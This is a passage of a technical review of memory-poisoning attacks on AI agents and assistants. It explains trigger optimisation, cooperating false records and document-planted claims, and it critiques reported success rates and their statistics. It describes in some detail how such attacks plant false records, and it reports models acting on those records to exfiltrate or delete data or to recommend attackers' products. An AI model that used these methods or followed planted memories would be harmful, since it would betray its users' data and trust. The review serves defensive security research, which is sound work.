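A lower loss means the action is more probable. Chen and colleagues give the upper limit as 0.8, but this loss is never above zero, so every trigger would satisfy it. They presumably mean that the probability should be at least 0.8.

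The **coherence** loss measures how unexpected the triggered request is to a small language model. For a request of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$L_{\text{coh}}(z) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{small}}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Fluent text has a low loss, so this limit helps the trigger pass a filter that looks for gibberish.

The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time. It shortlists replacements using the gradient of the first two losses, which shows how they change with each token. It then discards candidates that read badly or make the target action less likely. The attacker needs access to the embedding model, or to a similar one, to compute the gradient.

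### An example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the office assistant's memory holds three genuine records and one false one, all with coordinates invented for this example. The manager's normal request to pay Northgate lies at $(0.96, 0.28)$. Adding the trigger moves it to $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

| Record | Coordinates | Distance to normal request | Distance to triggered request |
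|---|---|---|---|
| A: Northgate's bank account | $(1, 0)$ | 0.28 | 1.90 |
| B: Northgate's invoice date | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.36 | 1.60 |
| C: another supplier's discount | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| False record | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | 1.64 | 0.28 |

The last figure, for example, is

$$\sqrt{(-0.8 + 0.6)^2 + (0.6 - 0.8)^2} = \sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$$

All the vectors have length 1, so the nearest record also has the highest cosine similarity. If the assistant fetches one record, the normal request retrieves the genuine bank account and the triggered request retrieves the false record. The centre of the three genuine records is at about $(0.8, 0.47)$. The trigger increases the request's distance from that centre from 0.25 to 1.61, and the uniqueness loss rewards this increase.

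If the assistant fetches two records, the triggered request also retrieves record C. Studies differ on whether this counts as success. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned records, counts a retrieval as successful if at least one fetched record is false. Chen and colleagues require all fetched records to be false, because some agents choose the most useful record from those they fetch. Under their rule, the attacker would need a second false record close to the first.

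### What the AgentPoison tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and EHRAgent, the health-records agent that Dong and colleagues also attacked. EHRAgent normally starts with four records, as it did in the MINJA tests. Chen and colleagues added 700 more because almost every attack they tried worked against a memory that small.

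The table gives averages over four combinations of language model and embedding model. The action rate is how often the model chose the attacker's action when every fetched record was false.

| Agent | False records | Share of store (%) | Retrieval rate (%) | Action rate (%) | End-to-end rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 0.09 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 57.5 |
| Question answering | 4 | 0.04 | 63.8 | 43.1 | 68.5 |
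| Health records | 2 | 0.29 | 98.4 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

Across all three agents, Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 81.2 percent for retrieval, 59.4 percent for action and 62.6 percent end to end. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they claim an average attack success rate of at least 80 percent on each agent, with a poison rate below 0.1 percent. In the version on the conference website, they claim at least 88 percent, with a poison rate of up to 1 percent. In the final paper's results, only retrieval averages at least 80 percent overall, and its rate is below 80 percent for the question-answering agent. No stage averages 88 percent overall. The poison rate is below 0.1 percent for two agents but nearly 0.3 percent for EHRAgent.

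The end-to-end rates are not the product of the other two rates. For the question-answering agent, that product would be about 27 percent, but the measured rate was 68.5 percent. This is probably because any wrong or unhelpful answer counted as an end-to-end success for the attack, whatever caused it. Without an attack, the agent already failed on 33 to 53 percent of questions, depending on the configuration, so the attack added only about 20 to 30 percentage points.

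For the driving agent, an attack succeeded end to end if the planned path strayed too far from the correct one over the next three seconds. GCG, an older method for optimising triggers, filled the search results with false records in only 12 to 32 percent of these tests, yet its end-to-end rate was 37 to 43 percent. Some of the bad paths may come from searches that returned only some false records, and some from the agent's ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report an end-to-end rate for an unattacked agent, which would help separate the two causes.

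On EHRAgent, the end-to-end rate measured how often the agent issued a command to delete data. With one Llama configuration, this rate was 68.9 percent, while the action rate was 7.7 percent. The agent must often have issued the command without first writing the reasoning step that counted as the attacker's action.

Accuracy on requests without the trigger changed little. Chen and colleagues report an average drop of 0.74 points, which matches their table only if improvements in accuracy count as zero. The largest drop was 4 points, for the question-answering agent.

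### Which parts of the attack matter

The uniqueness loss contributed most to retrieval. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the retrieval rate fell from 80 to 57 percent for the driving agent, from 66 to 26 percent for question answering and from 99 to 66 percent for EHRAgent. Removing the compactness loss also lowered all three rates, but by less. Removing the target loss lowered the action rate by only 1 to 7 points, so the false examples seem to influence the agent enough without relying much on the trigger's wording.

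Chen and colleagues attacked the driving agent without inventing a bad action. They took genuine experiences in which the car had correctly stopped and added the trigger to the recorded request. The agent then associated the trigger with stopping.

They also report a retrieval rate of 62 percent with a single false record in the store. They count a retrieval only when every fetched record is false, so the agent must have fetched just one. An agent that fetches five would have four genuine examples beside the false one, so we can't infer its behavior from the 62 percent.

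A trigger can still work after its wording changes. On the driving agent, the retrieval rate was still 66 percent after another model rephrased the trigger, but fell to 47 percent when three random letters were inserted into it. Rephrasing the user's whole request was a much stronger defence for EHRAgent, where it reduced the end-to-end rate from 58.3 to 17 percent, but it barely helped the other two agents. Triggers also transferred to embedding models the attacker had not optimised them for, including an OpenAI model available only through its API. They transferred best between models with similar training.

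In all these tests, the user's request contains the trigger. An attacker who edits the memory store has no obvious way to make this happen unless users would type the phrase anyway.

### Tests on newer memory systems

The AgentPoison experiments used embedding models published between 2019 and 2023 and placed the false records directly in the store. *MemPoison* (May 2026) found that AgentPoison does much worse when a memory writer rewrites the text first.

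Later attacks require less access. In *InjecMEM*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the attacker cannot read or edit the store. The attack combines a command with an "anchor", a passage written to match a whole topic whichever retrieval method the agent uses. Tian, Zhang and colleagues describe retrieval as reliable across several memory systems, with no effect on requests about other topics, but the figures that Lin and colleagues cite suggest that retrieval failed more than half the time on one system.

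*ER-MIA* (2026) also assumes that the attacker sees neither the model's weights nor the records it retrieves. It tests several models and long-term memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. It concludes that similarity between embeddings is enough to do harm, but it measures how much the answers got worse, and making answers worse is easier than making an agent take a particular action.

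*MemVenom* (2026) extends the triggered approach to web agents that remember images as well as text. When the trigger was on the page, the false records stayed near the top of the results regardless of how many records the agent fetched, and the agent rarely retrieved them without it. With an older attack on document collections, adapted for comparison, the agent also retrieved false records on pages without the trigger. *MemMorph* (2026) uses a few records to change which tool an agent selects, but its attacker has full knowledge of the memory module, and the tests cover only single decisions.

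An agent can also retrieve false records that have no trigger. Srivastava and He (2025) planted invented accounts of successful tasks in the memory of a data-analysis agent. A small number of these records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary work.

Retrieving a false record may not be enough for an attack to succeed. *EvolvAttack* (2026) compares attacks on agents that read images, using a simulated memory that selects records by recency, similarity or past reward. An attack that relied only on the memory had an ASR of 10 percent under all three selection methods. The paper's own backdoor had an ASR of zero before the agent had any memory, and 100 percent once the agent had memory and retrieved records by recency. The simulation covers only adding and fetching records, so these rates may not hold for a complete agent.

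### Records that work together

An attacker who plants only one record has to make it harmful enough to change the agent's behaviour, which also makes it easier to notice. *MemIncept*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes an attack that avoids this problem by spreading the influence over several harmless-looking records. The attacker plants them by sending ordinary-looking requests, which the agent stores.

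In the office example, an employee might leave three notes in the shared assistant's memory. The first says that Northgate's Leeds branch now issues the company's invoices, the second that the branch does its own banking, and the third gives the branch's account number. Each note looks routine. If the assistant retrieves all three when the manager asks it to pay Northgate, it has a reason to use the new account.

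MemIncept finds such sets with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a group of requests and keeps the better versions. The forward pass favours groups that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome. The backward pass favours requests that resemble what the victim is likely to ask, so that the agent will retrieve the resulting records. The search needs no access to the agent's internals.

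According to the abstract, the attack clearly outperformed single-record attacks on a range of agents, succeeded about as often as openly malicious records, and was difficult for both automated filters and people to spot. The abstract gives no percentages, so we can't use it to compare MemIncept with AgentPoison or tell how much each stage contributed.

Such a set resembles a composite trigger, but an attacker building a composite backdoor trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, whereas an ordinary model uses whatever records it is given. Two of the three notes about Northgate might sometimes be enough to mislead it. To find out whether the records work only together, researchers would have to test every subset, as Huang and colleagues did with their trigger keys.

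Cooperating records also make retrieval harder. If an attack needs three records and the agent fetches each with a probability of 80 percent, the chance of getting all three is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

when the retrievals are independent, and up to 80 percent when the records tend to come up together. MemIncept's backward pass should push the rate towards the higher figure, because it draws all the records towards the same future requests. If the agent fetches only two records at a time, however, the chance is zero.

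## From stored record to harmful action: results on current assistants

A model can ignore a false record even when the record is in its context. Pulipaka and colleagues measured every stage of the attack, from writing the record to using it, on six recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They assume a content attacker, who plants text in a document or web page that the user gives the assistant to read. The text causes the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. For example, a drinks company's web page might lead the assistant to remember that the user prefers its brand, and the user would notice nothing until they asked for help with a shopping list.

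### How the researchers tested the attack

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find one piece of text meant to work with any document and any false claim. Kimi K2.5 generated wordings, GLM-4.7-Flash read documents that contained them, and Kimi K2.5 then critiqued the failures. The search produced 30 candidates, and the researchers chose the one that did best on two older Claude models. The search and selection used none of the six models in the main tests, so the results show how well the attack transfers to models it wasn't designed for.

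They combined the text with 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false claim. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the claim was about what the assistant says, such as a favourite brand, a political belief or an invented health condition. In the other 200, it was about what an agent does with its tools, such as where it sends exported files. These are called behaviour claims and action claims below.

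In each test, either the model called a memory tool or a separate manager program selected what to store. The researchers copied each provider's memory tool as closely as they could, relying partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). A write counted as successful only if the stored record kept the meaning of the attacker's claim.

The later stages used 400 of the claims. Each was put in a memory with harmless records, and a new conversation was started without the document. Half of the new requests were close to the subject of the claim and half were distant from it. For example, if the office assistant has stored a claim that the manager wants copies of all payment files sent to an outside address, a request to pay Northgate is close, while a request to draft a job advertisement is distant.

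### How often the assistants stored the claim

The table gives write rates in percent.

| Model | Behaviour claims, memory tool | Behaviour claims, manager | Action claims, memory tool | Action claims, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
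| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Every model except possibly DeepSeek V4 Pro stored fewer claims when a separate manager controlled the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that the attack then has to get past two models, because the assistant must mention the claim in its reply and the manager must save it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an appendix gives the write rate for behaviour claims with the memory tool as 82.2 percent instead of 96.2, which would put it below the rate with a manager.

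The wording of the planted text strongly affected whether the assistant saved it. An older attack puts the claim in a fake user review. With the memory tool, its write rate for behaviour claims was at most 4.2 percent on the two GPT models and zero on Claude, but 62 to 79 percent on the other three models. In a smaller test with 30 documents, texts that openly asked the assistant to save something had an average write rate of 96 percent on Kimi K2.6 and 98 percent on GPT-5.4, compared with 3 and 8 percent for texts that only hinted at the fact. GhostWriter, by contrast, got plain false statements into memory almost every time, but mostly in memory designs that keep nearly everything they receive.

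GPT-5.5's near-perfect write rate also depends on the software around it. The researchers ran three of the models with one another's system prompts, memory tools and document formats, using 100 document–claim pairs. GPT-5.5 stored 97 percent of the claims in the OpenAI-style setup, 3 percent in the Anthropic-style one and 1 percent in the Google-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 36 percent in the Anthropic-style setup and 77 percent in the OpenAI-style one.

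Some of Claude's resistance came from the model itself, since in the OpenAI-style arrangement it stored only 56 percent of action claims, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.5 and 100 percent for Gemini. But a company that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.5 can't assume that the 99.8 percent in the table applies to it, because its rate could be higher or lower.

When Claude didn't store a behaviour claim with the memory tool, it openly refused in 41.9 percent of cases, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. Most of the other models usually ignored the text without comment, which protects the memory equally well but leaves the user unaware that the document is hostile.

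The attack didn't depend on the document's language. For 200 documents in 20 languages other than English, with the planted text in English, the memory tool's write rates ranged from 66 percent for Claude to 99.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Close and distant requests

In the main retrieval test, another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the new request and selected the stored records that seemed relevant. The researchers measured use separately by putting the false record in the context every time. All figures are percentages for action claims, where use means that the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action.

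| Model | Retrieval, close | Retrieval, distant | Use, close | Use, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 13 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 13 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 14 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 13 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95 | 18 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95 | 15 | 80 | 11 |

Retrieval was 94 to 98 percent for close requests and 13 to 18 percent for distant ones, although an appendix gives 19 percent for GPT-5.5 with distant requests. Behaviour claims showed the same pattern, with retrieval at 90 to 95 percent for close requests and 3 to 8 percent for distant ones. Use was 42 to 85 percent for close requests and 0 to 6 percent for distant ones.

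The low retrieval rates for distant requests depend on a model choosing the records. When the researchers used embeddings instead, with 40 to 60 records in memory, the agent retrieved the false action record for 98 to 99 percent of distant requests, even when it fetched only five. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between requests to a tool-using agent and planted instructions about how to work. An agent whose memory already held many genuine work instructions might retrieve the false one less often. For behaviour claims, fetching five records instead of 15 reduced retrieval for distant requests from 34–44 percent to 3–6 percent.

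A false record seems to work best when the model can mistake it for useful background. If the user asks for a meal plan and the memory includes a false health condition, adapting the plan to that condition seems helpful. The assistant can still do what the user asked, so neither the user nor the assistant has an obvious reason to stop. The agents used false records in 27 of 30 server administration tasks but only 5 of 54 social media tasks.

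Claims that would lead to data theft were among the hardest to get into memory. Once they were in the context, however, the models acted on them in 44 to 67 percent of cases, with close and distant requests combined. This fits the earlier MemPoison finding that safety training protects an agent better when it chooses what to store than when it reads its own notes.

The study's best-known figure, that false records caused harmful actions in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, covers only close requests with the record already in the context. Over all requests, close and distant, the agents used the record in 546 of 1,200 runs, or 45.5 percent. The results don't support the abstract on the conference website, where Pulipaka and colleagues describe the 60 to 89 percent as a share of successful injections, which would include records that the agent stored but never retrieved.

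For behaviour claims, a language model rated the record's influence from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as use, but most of the counted cases were more than a passing mention. GPT-5.4 showed some influence in 21 percent of conversations and strong influence in 16 percent. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 45.5 and 38 percent.

### From the document to the action

To get end-to-end rates, Pulipaka and colleagues followed the same claims through all three stages for five models, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used about 100 claims for each model and type of request. The table covers action claims, with the memory tool for writing and a language model for retrieval. The first four columns of figures are for close requests. The retrieval and use rates include only claims that passed the previous stage. All figures are percentages.

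| Model | Write | Retrieval | Use | End-to-end, close | End-to-end, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 | 3.0 |

With GPT-5.4 and close requests, 81 of 100 claims got into memory, and the assistant retrieved 73 of those and acted on 63. With distant requests, 79 got into memory, but it retrieved only 11 and acted on 3. Claude's two rates of 100 percent are based on only three stored claims, so the 60 percent in the earlier use test is a better guide to how it treats a false record.

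The write rate for GPT-5.4 is 16 points lower here than in the first table, probably because these figures come from a different version of the attack. If so, the strongest version could have a somewhat higher end-to-end rate.

When the request was close, the end-to-end rate for behaviour claims was 41 percent for GPT-5.4, 52 percent for Claude, 58 percent for GPT-5.5, 69 percent for Kimi and 74 percent for Gemini. For distant requests, it was zero or 1 percent. Claude's strong resistance to action claims did not extend to false preferences and beliefs, which look more like ordinary things to remember.

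An attacker who can try several wordings does slightly better. If a claim counts as stored when at least one wording succeeds, the end-to-end rate for action claims with close requests rises from 3 to 8 percent for Claude and from 60 to 70 percent for Gemini. The rate rises by at most 3 percentage points for the other three models.

Other retrieval methods mainly change the results for distant requests. When the assistant puts its whole memory into the context, distant requests led to the attacker's action in 7 to 11 percent of attempts on four of the models and in none on Claude. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate rates of up to 27.5 percent for retrieval by embeddings, with the highest on Gemini.

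That estimate is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that Gemini would use a record found by embeddings as often as one selected by the language model, which it used 5 times out of 12. But the language model had picked those 12 because they seemed relevant. When Gemini saw every stored record, relevant or not, it used the false one in only 10.6 percent of cases with distant requests.

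### Trials in live products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the providers' own websites. The false claim was saved to memory in 24 of 25 trials on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. An appendix reports 16 of 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some Gemini trials, the assistant replied that it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the settings. In others, it replied that it could not form memories.

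These trials measured only storage. They do not show that the assistants later retrieved the claims or acted on them.

The researchers also chose the 25 cases for each product from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. On Claude, all six action claims they tried got into memory, although the laboratory write rate for such claims was 6.5 percent. The trials are therefore more useful as a check on the reconstructed test software than as an estimate of how often attacks succeed. The chosen attacks seldom failed on three of the four products, which suggests that the software was a reasonable copy of those three.

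### Ten agents without defences

The *MemPoison* benchmark covers a wider range of attacks, on mostly older or smaller models. It has 1,227 cases, which human reviewers selected from a much larger set of drafts and corrected. Each case has a harmless history, planted content, a later question, a correct answer and the answer the attacker wants. The researchers ran each case with and without the planted content, using ten models and three kinds of memory, and repeated the tests five times.

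The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent's later answer matches the attacker's. This is an end-to-end rate, but the questions were written to bring up the false record, so it is most comparable to the results for close requests above. Without any defence, the rate ranged from 54.7 percent for GPT-4o to 66.9 percent for GPT-5 and averaged 62.6 percent. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o, although it also answered more questions correctly with an unpoisoned memory.

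Few of these successes can be ordinary mistakes. Without the planted content, the agents answered correctly 94.4 percent of the time, and nearly all their other answers were ambiguous or matched neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. When the researchers removed the planted records from the retrieved set, between 89 and 96 percent of the answers that had matched the attacker's became correct, depending on the type of attack.

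Single records that were openly harmful succeeded least often, at 45.4 percent. Attacks spread over several plausible records succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, limited by the need to retrieve all the pieces together. Records that apply only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report, succeeded most often, at 76.7 percent. Such a record names the task it applies to, which should make it easy to retrieve during that task and makes it look relevant when the model reads it.

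Content from tool outputs and from other agents corrupted later answers more often than content from the user, even though an agent has more reason to trust its user. This may be because models treat a tool result as an established fact but a user's message as something to respond to. The reviewers' selection may also have left the three groups with different sets of attacks. Still, the result suggests that tests using only chat messages underestimate the risk to an assistant that reads email and web pages.

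Memory that stores text unchanged was the most vulnerable. Layered summaries weakened some attacks, and memory that breaks text into separate facts was the most resistant, which matches the earlier results for memory systems that rewrite what they receive. The best combination of defences reduced the average attack success rate to 10.7 percent.

### Demonstrations in products

Security companies have shown that memory poisoning can work outside research test suites. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in 2025 that a malicious web page could corrupt an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, mentions earlier demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These products change often, so the earlier demonstrations are evidence about past versions.

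Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The planted content affected every project and session, even after a reboot, and caused the agent to give insecure advice. A Cisco researcher calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the software security non-profit OWASP, and explains that a routine developer workflow could trigger it. Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which removed the capability from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

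In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a poisoned record can also reach other users and an agent's subagents. How far it spreads would depend on how much memory and context they share. All these accounts come from Cisco staff, but Anthropic's change to the product is good evidence that the weakness was real.

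IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proof of concept that Forcepoint, another security company, built with a travel assistant. The attacker creates a web page that looks like an official booking notice and includes text that human visitors can't see. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program extracts all the text and passes it to the model, which can't distinguish the hidden parts from the visible ones. The model stores the attacker's text as a useful fact and later recommends a fake travel provider.

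IT Pro gives no success rate for this attack. The attack worked because the browser tool read invisible text. A tool that discarded such text would have stopped this version, but not one that placed a false statement in plain view.

### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence that memory poisoning is used in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one of these buttons opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them are freely available.

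Because the instruction arrives as part of the user's request, an assistant that treats commands in web pages and documents as untrusted might still follow it.

Microsoft counted attempts to steer assistants, and Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* also describes attempts. We can't tell from the number of prompts how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their recommendations, but the laboratory results suggest that some could. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial claims were among the easiest to get into memory, and that claims promoting a product or brand influenced an average of 41.5 percent of later conversations when the record was in the context. But they delivered those claims in documents, so the rates may not apply to a prefilled prompt.

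In November 2026, O'Flaherty wrote that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, citing David Kasabji's view that it is mainly researchers who demonstrate it. This is consistent with Microsoft's report if "attackers" means criminals and not companies looking for customers. The Cisco and Forcepoint examples also fit Kasabji's view, since both came from researchers.

His view is still weak evidence that criminal use is rare, because successful attacks would be hard to find. Microsoft's examples were in links on websites anyone could inspect. A false bank account number in a private email leaves no public trace, and the wrong payment might follow weeks later. Unless the company checks where the assistant got the number, it could easily blame the payment on an ordinary mistake.

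## What a success rate near 100 percent means

Early in their 2025 survey, Ferrag and colleagues list the success rates of eight attacks. The highest are 100 percent for the Composite Backdoor Attack and about 100 percent for DemonAgent. They write that these rates show "just how vulnerable LLM-powered agent workflows have become" to manipulated inputs and to exploits of protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate with tools and each other.

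The list is weak evidence for that claim. It gives each attack's success rate but not what counted as a success, what access the attacker had or how many trials were run, and none of the eight attacks targets a protocol. Ferrag and colleagues also present the two backdoors as the extreme cases of a trend among jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an unaltered model to ignore its safety training. A jailbreak that works 90 percent of the time exposes a weakness in a model the attacker did not train, but a backdoor's maker trains the weakness into the model, so a 100 percent success rate mainly shows that the training worked.

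### What the high rates count

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports 100 percent success against a language model that labelled the emotion in short messages. The model was not an agent and had no tools or memory. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents in *DemonAgent*, but the attacker's compromised tools ran the harmful code themselves, so the result is a poor guide to the model's judgement.

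The table compares these two results with other very high rates, all from attacks on agents or assistants with memory.

| Attack | Rate (%) | Event counted | What the attacker already controlled | Model and task | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite backdoor, Huang and colleagues | 100 | The model answers "joy" | All of the model's training, and both trigger words in the prompt | LLaMA-7B, labelling emotions | 1,000 prompts, average of three evaluations |
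| DemonAgent, Zhu and colleagues | About 100 | A program writes a file that stands for stolen data | The agent's tools and the wording of the requests | Three models on nine sets of agent tasks | 27 pairings of model and task set |
| Chain-of-Trigger | 100 at each step | The agent takes the next malicious action | The model's training and the first key in the request | AgentLM-7B, online shopping | 393 trajectories |
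| Collaborative Shadows | 100 | A program writes stolen data to a file | Tools, part of each request and access to every agent's memory | GPT-4.1, database tasks | 100 tasks |
| MINJA | 100 | The agent repeats the attacker's reasoning | An account on an agent that logs every task in shared memory | GPT-4, multiple-choice questions | 90 questions, each in several versions |
| Document attack, Pulipaka and colleagues | 99.8 | The assistant stores the false claim | Text in a document that the user supplies | GPT-5.5 with a memory tool | 500 document–claim pairs |
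| The same attack in a live product | 96 | The product saves the false claim | The same, with attacks that had already worked in the laboratory | ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 | 25 |

The last three rows are write rates, so a trial counts as a success before any harm has occurred. But the document attack requires control of only one document, which is far less access than the other attacks need. Its 99.8 percent write rate is arguably more worrying than a 100 percent success rate for an attacker who trained the model.

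### What would have happened without the attack

An unpoisoned LLaMA-7B also answered "joy" to 16.5 percent of the prompts that contained both trigger words, partly because some test messages were happy ones whose correct label is "joy". Huang and colleagues include these messages when they calculate the ASR but leave them out of the false trigger rate. The unpoisoned model wrongly answered "joy" in only 2 to 3 percent of trials, so most of the 16.5 percent were probably correct answers.

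If $a$ is the measured ASR and $b$ is the rate without the attack, the attack changed this share of the cases that could still change:

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

The formula assumes that the attack never prevents an answer the attacker would have got anyway. The 100 percent for LLaMA-7B survives the correction, because the backdoor also changed the answer to every message that the clean model would have labelled differently. Lower rates shrink. At a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, the same model's ASR of 28.1 percent becomes

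$$\frac{0.281-0.165}{1-0.165} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percent. For LLaMA-30B at a ratio of 5 percent, an ASR of 50.3 percent becomes 41 percent.

The correction matters most when the attacker wants something a model often does without an attack, such as choosing a common label or giving a wrong answer. An agent that hasn't been attacked almost never sends a company's data to a stranger, so the success rate of a data theft attack needs little or no correction.

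### When ASR means storage

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" (ASR) for storage alone and measure later influence separately. Across both agents, they report an average ASR of 50.46 percent and an average rate of later influence of 41.05 percent. Readers used to backdoor ASRs could easily mistake the 50 percent for the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour. We can estimate that share by averaging the end-to-end rates of the separate attacks with equal weight, which gives about 5 percent for OpenClaw, 43 percent for Hermes and 24 percent across the two.

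Multiplying the two published averages gives 21 percent instead. This is too low because Hermes scored higher on both rates, and averaging each rate separately doesn't account for that.

### How many trials are behind a rate

A perfect score in a small test is compatible with a much lower true rate. If an attack works with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, all $n$ of them succeed with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent lower bound for $p$:

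$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all successful | Lower bound (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting on the three action claims that it had stored and retrieved |
| 10 | 74 | MINJA on a pair of terms with ten test questions |
| 100 | 97 | Collaborative Shadows with GPT-4.1 on database tasks |
| 393 | 99.2 | AgentLM-7B at one step of Chain-of-Trigger |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | The composite backdoor in LLaMA-7B |

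Huang and colleagues averaged three evaluations, but each used the same trained model, so treating them as 3,000 independent trials would overstate the evidence.

A test with a few failures needs a different formula. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples and rates near 0 or 1. With an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

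For the 24 successes in 25 trials on ChatGPT, this gives an interval of about 80 to 99 percent. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give 88 to 104 percent, and a success rate above 100 percent is impossible.

Pulipaka and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample from their own results 1,000 times, with replacement, and see how much the rate varies. This breaks down when every trial has the same outcome, because every new sample is then identical. The fake user review, for example, never got an action claim into Claude's memory in 200 attempts, and the bootstrap interval for this result is 0.0 ± 0.0. The bound above, applied to failures, allows a true rate of up to

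$$1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percent. An attacker who can send thousands of documents would care about the difference between 1.5 percent and zero.

All these intervals account only for random variation among similar trials. The 25 attacks tried on ChatGPT had already succeeded in the laboratory, so even the lower end of their interval could be too high for attacks in general. The intervals also leave out errors by the language models that judge whether a record matches the attacker's claim.

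Changing the software can affect a success rate much more than sampling error does. In the setup where a separate program manages the memory, GPT-5.5's write rate for behaviour claims was 75 percent, plus or minus about 4 points. Pulipaka and colleagues then passed the same conversations, based on 70 documents, through five manager models. GPT-5.5's write rate ranged from 11 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 53 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same two managers also gave the lowest and highest average rates across all six assistants, at 24 and 64 percent. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the manager, so their results for this setup may be higher than they would be with a manager that writes fewer claims to memory.

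### Multiplying the stages

Since a write rate measures only the first stage, it is tempting to correct it with rates for the other two. A write rate of 99.8 percent, a retrieval rate of 15 percent and a use rate of 60 percent give

$$0.998 \times 0.15 \times 0.60 \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percent. All three rates appear in the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, but they belong to different assistants. The write rate is GPT-5.5's for behaviour claims. The retrieval rate comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, for action claims and distant requests, and the use rate from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for action claims and close requests. No assistant in the study has an end-to-end rate of 9 percent for this reason. GPT-5.5's measured rate for behaviour claims was 58 percent with close requests and zero with distant ones.

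The calculation still illustrates why a nearly perfect storage rate doesn't guarantee a high rate of later harm. An end-to-end rate can't be higher than the rate at its weakest stage.

Multiplying separately measured rates gives a more accurate estimate of the end-to-end rate when all the rates cover the same model, type of claim and type of request. The next table compares this estimate with the measured end-to-end rate, in percent, for action claims with close requests.

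| Model | Product of separate rates | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9 | 63.0 |
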